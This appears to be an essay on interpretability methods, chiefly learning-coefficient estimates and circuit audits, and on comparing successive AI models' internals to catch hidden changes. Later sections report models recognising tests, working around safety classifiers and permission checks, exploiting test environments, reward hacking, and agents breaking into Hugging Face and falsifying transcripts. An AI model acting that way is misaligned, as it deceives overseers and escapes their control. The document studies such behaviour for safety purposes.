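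They suggest decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, but leave this to future work. It would show directly what the fine-tuning added. Like subtracting activity, this would not work between models of different widths. A developer could instead decompose each model and match parts needed on the same text, after checking how well two decompositions of a single model match.

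Unlike tensor similarity, parameter decomposition depends on inputs. The helper network learns from ordinary text which parts are needed, and the method always treats the remainder Δ as unneeded. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in that text, the rule behind it could end up in Δ and go unexamined.

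## Learning-coefficient estimates and stages of training

The *local learning coefficient*, written λ, is a single number that measures how far a model's weights can move before the model gets worse. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same outputs. Researchers can estimate λ for an ordinary transformer at every checkpoint without knowing its mechanism, and some use the estimates to find when the model changes internally during training.

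### Counting constrained directions

Let K be the rise in loss when the weights move away from their trained values. For a small tolerance ε, take all the nearby weight settings with K below ε, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks toward zero, this volume shrinks like a power of ε, and λ is that power:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant. Some models have an extra logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly.

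Suppose the data determine all d weights, so that K = w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d². The settings with K below ε then fill a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. With two weights, making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example K = (u + v)², where two weights can move freely as long as their sum stays the same. The settings where K is less than ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length doesn't depend on ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the strip's area only 10 times smaller, so λ = 1/2 even though there are two parameters.

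Suppose two copies with outgoing weights of 0.5 replace a unit with an outgoing weight of 1. The output depends only on the sum of the two outgoing weights, so if they change by u and v, the loss rises in proportion to (u + v)². The pair therefore has λ = 1/2, the same as the single weight it replaced. The copies' incoming weights are less free to change, because moving them in opposite directions makes the copies respond differently. But the loss then rises more slowly than the square of the change, so each of these directions adds less than 1/2 to λ. Duplicating a whole unit may therefore raise λ, but by less than half the number of added weights.

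Different shapes of loss can have the same λ:

| Rise in loss K | λ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | Both weights are fully constrained |
| 100u² + v² | 1 | Steepness doesn't affect λ |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | Only the sum is constrained |
| u² | 1/2 | v is unused |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 1/2 | Both weights are weakly constrained |

Equal values of the learning coefficient λ are weak evidence that two networks work alike. λ also depends on the data used to measure the loss. If none of the text contains a backdoor's trigger, weights that matter only for the trigger can change without affecting the loss, so they don't add to λ.

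### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a model with millions of weights. Researchers instead let the weights wander near their trained values and record how much the loss rises on average. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe the usual estimate:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at the trained weights)

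Each step of the walk moves the weights toward lower loss, pulls them back toward their trained values and adds random noise. nβ scales the move toward lower loss, and γ scales the pull. The researcher also chooses the step size and the number and length of the walks. The estimate can diverge if the steps are too large, and it doesn't settle before the walk ends if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the weights can move away to a solution with lower loss.

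If the loss rises as w² and the pull is negligible, the average rise during the walk is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct value. In practice the pull does matter. For a loss that rises quadratically, a formula from Ji and colleagues implies that a direction with curvature μ, the second derivative of the loss, contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which researchers have used for Pythia models, a direction contributes 0.495 to the estimate if its curvature is 1,000, 0.25 if it is 10, and 0.045 if it is 1. By definition, each of these directions adds 1/2 to λ. The estimate therefore reflects mainly the directions that are steep enough for the chosen settings.

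Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes neither the network's function nor its learning coefficient, λ. But it lowers the loss's curvature a hundredfold for the incoming weights and raises it a hundredfold for the outgoing one, so the estimate of λ can change even though λ itself doesn't.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tested the effect of γ by sampling around the same trained model with different settings. The estimate varied log-linearly with γ, and the paper concludes that estimates are comparable only if the settings stay constant.

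Checkpoints from the middle of training are also a problem, because λ is defined at a minimum of the loss and a model that is still learning usually isn't at one. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that where the loss simply slopes, the walk drifts downhill and the estimate becomes negative, by an amount that depends on the strength of the pull.

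One alternative uses the variance of the loss during the walk and needs no baseline. But researchers usually calculate the loss on small random batches, which adds noise. In one set of digit-recognition experiments, Cai estimated that this noise made up 77.5% of the variance at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After correction, the measure fell and then rose again in all five networks. Without the correction, it fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every network, so the noise had hidden a turning point.

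A few simple models have known values of λ. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, for which λ = ½r(200 − r). The estimates followed a curve of the same shape, with coefficients 13% to 14% too low. For polynomials, λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower.

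High powers of numbers with magnitude below 1 are tiny, so changing their coefficients barely changes the loss, and the sampler can vary them almost freely. This is a more likely explanation than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials become the same function when the inputs lie in a limited range, because two different polynomials can't agree everywhere on an interval. The largest polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 data points could determine.

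### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with two layers of attention, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling, and used them to divide training into five stages. They then checked what else had changed in each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
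|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. This is good evidence that estimates of λ can detect important changes without anyone specifying them in advance. But the evidence is based on timing, and the researchers say a causal link has not yet been established.

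A stage boundary is also a poor guide to where one mechanism ends and another begins. Induction heads and the previous-token heads they need belong to a single circuit, which formed partly before and partly after the boundary at 8,500 steps. Its heads had begun to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream before step 6,500, when attention patterns showed little sign of it. The fifth stage, by contrast, has a boundary but no known change in mechanism, and Hoogland and colleagues expect smaller changes to leave no visible plateau.

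In a second experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In the third and fourth stages of training, λ fell while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, a change that ordinary tests would miss. Many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, so the model read its answer from only a few dimensions. The researchers suggest that this explains part of the fall in λ. The worse results on large inputs show that the model's function changed, even though losing unused weights could leave its steps unchanged.

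### Which part changed, and on which data

A change in λ for the whole model doesn't show which part of the model changed. Researchers can estimate λ for a single attention head by letting only that head's weights vary and keeping all the others fixed. Ji and colleagues cite work in which these per-head estimates separated heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms were already known.

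The training data can provide another clue. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how giving one training example more weight affects the loss on another example. Its theory predicts that this influence can change sign between stages and peak at transitions, especially for the examples on which the old and new solutions differ most.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. At first, the example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" because the network was learning to tell animals from plants. Later, "dog" hindered learning about "sparrow" because the network was separating mammals from birds. Briefly removing examples did the most damage when their measured influence peaked. In language models, they also found that changes in influence aligned with known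 stages of training. Examples with a large peak in influence would be good test inputs for comparing the mechanism before and after a stage boundary.

Lakkapragada used the jump from memorizing to a general rule in modular addition to test whether λ can help to explain when a transition happens. Singular learning theory combines a model's loss L and its λ into a quantity called *free energy*, which for n examples is approximately

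nL + λ · log n

Lakkapragada tested the hypothesis that the change in free energy predicts how long the jump takes. Of 500 networks trained with a modulus of 53, 168 made the jump. The relationship was in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. On a second toy task, even the direction depended on how Lakkapragada detected transitions. The study did not compare networks that score as Clock with those that score as Pizza, which would have tested more directly whether λ responds to mechanism.

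### Comparing stages and values across sizes

Models of very different sizes go through similar stages in their *outputs*. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In every model, predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. Larger models later moved further away from the simplest patterns.

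These shared stages don't show that the models share a mechanism. Michaelov and colleagues also trained Mamba and RWKV models, which don't use ordinary attention, on the same text in the same order as a transformer. After the first 80 steps, the three designs' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even though the designs can't contain the same attention circuits. A match between the stages of a small and a large model could likewise come from their training text.

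Values of λ are harder to compare across network sizes than the order of stages is. In Lakkapragada's linear networks, λ is 950 with 10 hidden units and 1,800 with 20. Both networks multiply by two matrices, but the larger one has more parameters to determine. Lakkapragada also cites earlier work in which λ grew linearly with the modulus in networks that had learned modular addition. In another experiment, a wide network that memorized a wave had a lower estimated λ than a compact one that had learned the wave's general form. A larger model can therefore have a higher or lower λ for reasons other than a new mechanism.

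Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To check the estimates, they rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. The idea is that tightly constrained weights need finer rounding. For d weights and a tolerated rise in loss of ε, the theory gives approximately

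bits needed per weight = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Within each model, finer rounding became necessary as the estimated λ rose. Linear fits explained at least 98% of the variation over a large range of checkpoints, although the researchers excluded some checkpoints. This supports using the estimates to follow one model through training. But both measures also rise with training time in most of these models, which could explain part of the agreement.

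Comparing λ/d, the average λ per weight, between models of different sizes creates a false difference when parts are duplicated. In the earlier example, one outgoing weight has λ/d = 1/2 and two copies have λ/d = 1/4, although the mechanism is the same.

The sampler settings also varied with model size. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.000003 for the largest, and walks half as long for models with at least a billion parameters. These choices were practical because a single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a powerful GPU, but they make it hard to tell whether a difference in estimates between sizes comes from the models or the sampling.

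Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum shifted learning-coefficient estimates. The larger Pythia models were trained with lower learning rates, which could affect comparisons between Pythia models of different sizes.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) found that the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, affects which directions end up unconstrained and how clearly they stand out. The method examines these directions one at a time at a single checkpoint, without sampling. It distinguishes dead units, whose incoming and outgoing weights are both near zero, from symmetries that leave the function unchanged. This distinction could help explain why two estimates of λ differ, since a symmetry only lets different weights carry out the same steps.

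### Comparing responses to individual tokens

The same kind of sampling can show how a model responds to particular pieces of text. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, calculated a *susceptibility* for each attention head and each token in its context:

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss when the head's weights move, loss on this token − overall loss)

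The susceptibility is negative when changes to a head's weights that increase the overall loss also tend to make the correct token especially unlikely. In that case, the head probably helps to predict the token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head hinders that prediction. Each token has a list of susceptibilities, one for every head.

The researchers applied this to the model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that repeat an earlier sequence moved away from other tokens on a map of the susceptibilities. The map also showed a previously unnoticed group of spaces and line breaks, and it looked similar across four random seeds. But most of the variation was common to all heads. A single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training.

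*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to find 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens in Pythia 14M. The clusters reflect a token's role as well as its identity. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication falls in a different cluster from one used to format text. Different letters share a cluster when they are used as variables after a multiplication sign. About half of the clusters matched a feature in sparse autoencoders for Pythia 70M.

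Because heads in models of different sizes don't correspond one to one, Gordon and colleagues linked each token to its nearest neighbors in a larger model and checked whether tokens from the same Pythia 14M cluster still tended to link to each other. They measured *conductance*, roughly the share of a cluster's links that lead outside it. In all the models tested, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters scored significantly lower than random groups of tokens, which scored about 1.

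This shows that the larger models also respond similarly to the tokens within a cluster. It is weaker evidence about the steps of their computation, because two models can both treat multiplication signs as a group but process them differently. According to the researchers' theory, clusters form where the data contain a strong pattern. Random groups are also an easy baseline to beat, since many clusters consist of a single repeated token. A stricter baseline would use groups of the same token in different roles, and untrained models of the same sizes.

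When Gordon and colleagues searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances get noisier with more heads, and that responses to more patterns may blur the clusters together. So a lower count is not evidence that a larger model has fewer mechanisms.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) has since used susceptibilities on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that scores other models' answers. How to choose the sampling settings is still an open question. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) chose settings that kept sampling stable at every checkpoint, and left the robustness of this procedure to future work.

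### Testing the geometry against a known circuit

A change in λ is useful as a warning only if it coincides with a change in what the model's parts do. Ji and colleagues tested this at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, using a task that required closing nested brackets, as in ( [ ] ). A program would do this by keeping a list of the open brackets and closing the most recent one. With four types of bracket, the fully trained model predicted the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors (77%) were opening brackets, which were also valid at most of these positions.

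The researchers first used interventions alone to find a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. Early parts of the circuit encode each bracket and update a record of the open ones, and later parts use that record to determine which type must close and produce the answer. Deleting the directions that hold the record reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit is therefore a good independent reference, though not a complete account of the behavior.

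They then moved the weights of one component at a time and measured how quickly the model's predictions changed. Adding this up over all directions gives the component's total curvature. They compared this curvature with the component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions changed when they removed the component's output.

Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in curvature correlated with changes in causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components and only slightly higher inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49).

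Most of this agreement came from a trend common to the whole model. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between each component's curvature and the *median* causal effect across all components, almost the same as with the component's own effect. The correlation with the effect of another randomly chosen component was 0.26. A jump in one head's curvature is therefore weak evidence that that head has changed.

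A component's curvature can change even when its own weights do not. On average, changes in the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in curvature, changes in later parts of the model for 44%, and changes in earlier parts for 35%.

Counting the constrained directions is closer to λ than adding up their curvature, and it gave results more specific to each component. Changes in this count correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own causal effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. But the correlation with causal changes was much higher outside the circuit (0.47) than inside it (0.09). The researchers attribute this difference to circuit components mostly becoming stronger along directions that were already constrained.

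A component that becomes stronger in this way may only be using larger values in the same steps. If so, a count that stays the same could help tell a changed mechanism from a rescaled one. The experiment did not test whether the count would change if a component switched to different steps.

The count also depends on the cutoff between constrained and free directions, because the curvatures have no clear gap between large and small values. In one range, changing the sampler settings to include directions with a hundredth of the cutoff curvature would raise the estimate about sixteenfold.

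The standard sampler had a more basic problem. It moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate partly described models that behaved differently from the trained one. When the weights were pulled back toward their trained values strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected little besides the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore kept the movements small enough that the predictions barely changed. Earlier estimates for large models may have the same problem.

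However, the standard estimates tracked how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket (0.46), which none of the more local measures did.

Redundant parts remained difficult to assess. The eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another, so removing them all together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The sum of the heads' curvatures correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03). A separate measure of interactions between pairs of components did better than chance, but its correlation with the actual interactions was only about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

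These results come from one model and an artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the components' estimated λ had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their causal effects on the bracket strings. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. Agreement on a simple test may therefore not carry over to text where a developer would want a warning.

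## Comparing model generations as an early warning

Developers release new models in small, frequent steps. For example, Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and announced the next version ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is too little time to study each model from scratch, so developers rely partly on what they learned from the previous one. But if a larger model produces the same safe behavior through a different mechanism, tests of the old model may not predict what the new one does in unfamiliar situations.

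### The case for comparing models from the inside

The associative and parity-associative models of Li and colleagues show how a mechanism can predict a failure. All of them were perfectly accurate on sequences of 25 shuffles, and only someone who knew each model's algorithm could have predicted which ones would at first fail on sequences of 50. (The choice of algorithm had little to do with size, however.)

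Jiralerspong and Bricken argue for comparing the internals of new AI models with those of earlier ones, much as programmers use version control to review what changed in a program instead of rereading all of it. Such a comparison might reveal "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing behavioral test covers because nobody knew to look for them. Their example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please its users. They suggest that an internal comparison could have flagged the problem before release, but they did not test this.

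A more specific reason to look inside models is that some can tell when someone is testing them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of recent interpretability work, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activity. Suppose an older model also scored 0% but stayed there after the same subtraction. Both models would pass the test, but only the older model's result would be good evidence about its behavior outside tests. The comparison needs a control, such as subtracting a random direction of the same length, because any large disturbance can change what a model does.

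### Replies to the argument

One reply is that gradual release already reveals failures through behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes two problems that were found without comparing mechanisms. Monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester also saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files elsewhere.

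A check that was adequate for one generation of models can fail for the next. Anthropic found that about half of the computer-use environments in which it trained the model rewarded some form of hacking or left room for it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, attributes this to Anthropic not checking again with newer models after earlier ones couldn't find the hacks. The newer models could probably find them because they were more capable, rather than because their mechanism had changed, and repeating the old check on each new model would have been enough to catch the problem.

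It is less clear that repeated testing warns of an abrupt change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects some future model to bring a step change in biological risk and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Internal comparison would have to do better than behavioral tests here, and there is little evidence so far that it can.

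Another reply is that many mechanisms persist as models grow. Tigges and colleagues found attention heads that play the same roles in identifying indirect objects across most Pythia sizes, and the circuits for copying rare and common words were largely interchangeable. If real changes are rare, most alarms will be false. But this evidence comes from simple tasks and models with at most a few billion parameters, and there are exceptions, such as the latent planning that emerges in larger Qwen-3 models.

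A mechanism can also change harmlessly. If a developer's users never need to track more than 25 shuffles, nothing is lost when the next model switches to the parity-associative algorithm. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask which inputs the new mechanism would answer differently, and whether anyone will use the model on those inputs.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects to using these tools for reassurance. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little." Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that interpretability's value for earlier systems would justify the investment. On this view, a comparison can still serve as an alarm, but the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the old safety case still holds.

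### What developers and auditors do now

Anthropic's system card mostly compares successive models by their behavior. On an automated behavioral audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behavior than Claude Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5. The card's assessment of alignment risk starts from the company's August risk report and considers what the new model changes. Analyses of the model's internals take up about four of the card's more than 200 pages, in a chapter on how reliable the alignment assessment is. According to the review of the card, these analyses found issues similar to those in other recent models, including unspoken awareness of being tested and knowing fabrication. Finding the same kinds of problem in two models is useful, but it doesn't show that the same steps produce them in both.

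Anthropic had also used internal tools in earlier assessments. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it says it "experimented with" several, including sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company compared the model's internals at different points in training to follow how its awareness of being tested developed. Comparing checkpoints of one model is easier than comparing generations because the checkpoints have the same width and nearly the same coordinates.

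*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that puts a model's activations into words. It trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into a text description and the other to rebuild the activation from that text. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

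Descriptions in words could help compare generations because they don't depend on a layer's width or coordinates. But each model needs its own pair of translators, and two pairs might describe the same internal state differently. A developer would have to measure how often two pairs trained on the same model disagree before treating a difference between two models' descriptions as a difference between the models.

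These tools have played little part in the public investigation of at least one serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not query the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. Someone may still have examined the model's internals, but nothing in the public account depends on such an examination.

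This is partly because the tools are immature. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where they could measure progress directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named the work on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as an important influence on the decision. That work answered one practical question about the model without explaining the rest of it.

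*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now favors research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

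### Auditing claims registered in advance

He and colleagues have shown how an auditor can make a claim about mechanism with a known risk of error. They audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions, which gave 16 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they proceeded as follows:

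1. Search all the attention heads for small sets that might carry the answer.
2. Run a pilot to estimate how often patching each set from a second prompt gives that prompt's answer.
3. Register claims of the form "at most k heads are enough at threshold τ", together with the candidate sets and the number of interventions that each claim should need.
4. Draw new pairs of prompts, intervene on the model, and stop when the evidence is strong enough. The chance of certifying a false claim is at most 5%.
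5. Check the certified sets on a separate sample.

They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Every certified set also passed the separate check. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the range registered in advance. The ranges were meant to cover 80%, so they were slightly too wide. The researchers had already searched for promising sets and tested them in the pilot, which makes the high success rate less surprising.

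In a separate set of audits, He and colleagues examined how models refuse harmful requests. Five of the seven models refused most of them (65% to 91% of 572 requests). In each of the five, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify that removing a single direction from the residual stream would stop refusals more than 90% of the time. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of the harmful requests. Adding a direction made them refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests.

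Certifying that no small set of heads is enough takes many more interventions, because the auditor has to rule out every candidate set. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000, or roughly two per pair. The model with the fewest heads had 336, which form 56,280 pairs and about 6.3 million sets of three. At the same rate per set, ruling out every set of three in that model would take more than 11 million interventions.

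This difference in effort matters when comparing generations. Suppose an auditor has certified that refusal in the old model depends on one direction. Showing that some direction plays this role in the new model could take a few hundred interventions, even if the new model is wider and has different coordinates, because the auditor can search for the direction afresh. Testing directions one at a time can't show that no direction plays this role, because there are infinitely many. The auditor can practically register the claim that the old mechanism is still present and treat a failure to certify it within the predicted number of interventions as an alarm. The alarm would need further investigation, since a poor search or a noisy pilot could also cause the failure.

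He et al. did not test this use or compare any model with its successor. The largest model they audited has 7.6 billion parameters, and a method that works at that size may not work on a much larger frontier model. Above all, an audit covers only the claims that someone registers. If the next model still refuses by the old direction but also has a new mechanism that determines when it refuses, it could pass the audit while behaving differently on requests outside the sample.

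### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms if real changes in mechanism are rare. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 comparisons, 10 of which involve a real change, and the tool catches 90% of real changes and wrongly flags 5% of the other comparisons. It would correctly flag 9 comparisons and wrongly flag about 50. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how often mechanisms change between generations.

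| | Real change | No real change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| No alarm | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of about 59 alarms, or 15%, are real. If there were 100 real changes instead of 10, 67% of alarms would be real, and if there were only one, 2% would be. The same alarm can therefore deserve an urgent response or almost none, depending on how common real changes are, which the developer doesn't know.

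A developer can reach 1,000 comparisons with a single new model, since each feature, circuit or task counts as a separate comparison. The crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen had 131,072 features. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserved 5% of its features for those exclusive to one model, which at that size gives more than 6,500 candidates to check.

The table also helps explain Nanda's point about negative results. If the tool catches 90% of changes and raises no alarm, the chance of a real change falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which is fairly reassuring. If it catches just 20%, the chance falls only to 0.84%. A developer who doesn't know the catch rate can't tell which figure applies.

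### What a usable procedure needs

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the tool could flag no more than 9 of the 990 unchanged comparisons, a rate of about 0.9%. With seed baselines alone, a 5% rate takes 19 reference models and a 0.9% rate takes 109, even if the developer predicts the direction of the change. Few developers could train 109 models, even small ones.

HyperCloned copies take less compute to make than independently trained models, and the developer can use them to test whether the tool reports a new mechanism when only size has changed. At least a few models trained from different seeds are still needed to measure how much independently trained models differ. The developer would also want the comparison to cover several prompt formats, because circuits for the same task can vary with wording.

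Measuring the catch rate requires planted changes, which are deliberate alterations to a model's mechanism. If a tool catches all of 29 independent planted changes, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of changes like those. A tool with a true catch rate of 90% would catch all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. By the same reasoning, if the tool raises no alarms in 59 comparisons where the mechanism hasn't changed, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The developer has to choose the tool's settings before either test, or the settings may be fitted to the test examples.

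A planted change can expose a weak test. According to the review of Anthropic's card, the company trained a version of Opus to exploit flaws in its reward, and this model still passed the automated alignment assessment with a slightly better overall score. Tests may catch fewer natural changes than planted ones, however, because people tend to plant changes they already know how to describe. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* makes the related objection that the DeepMind team's approach includes no way to notice when a test task has stopped tracking the goal it stands for. Developers would need to keep adding new kinds of planted change, preferably made by people who don't know how the tool works.

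Following up each alarm with an intervention reduces false alarms and takes less compute than training a hundred models. Suppose the follow-up confirms 90% of the real changes and 5% of the false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first tool's. Then 8.1 real changes and about 2.5 false alarms remain, so 77% of confirmed alarms are real. If the follow-up instead confirms half of the false alarms because it shares the first tool's errors, about 25 of them remain and only 25% of confirmed alarms are real. A second similarity score with the same sensitivity to width would therefore be a poor follow-up. A better one would change the internal value in question and check whether the two models respond differently.

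Running more interventions can reduce sampling error. Under the bound that He and colleagues derived, lowering the chance of certifying a false claim from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the minimum number of interventions by only 2.3, because log(1000) is 6.9 and log(20) is 3.0. But more interventions can't fix a badly chosen claim. For example, if a backup head compensates when the main one is removed, repeating the same removal will give the same misleading result.

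The developer also needs to decide before the comparison what each result will lead to. Otherwise it would be easy to explain away an inconvenient alarm shortly before a release. One possible rule is:

- An unconfirmed alarm leads to an intervention.
- A confirmed change leads to new behavioral tests on inputs where the old and new steps should give different answers. The developer also repeats any old tests whose interpretation depended on the old mechanism.
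- The release waits if those tests show harmful behavior, or if the developer can't find out what the change affects in a use where failure would be serious.

How readily the developer should act depends on the burden of responding to a false alarm. When 15% of alarms are real, a follow-up that reliably prevents the harm is worth running if its burden is less than 15% of that harm. An intervention that takes a few hours of computing could easily meet this standard, while delaying a release for months might not. If there is no alarm, the developer should still run the full set of behavioral tests, because planted changes show how well the tool works only for the kinds of change that someone thought to plant.
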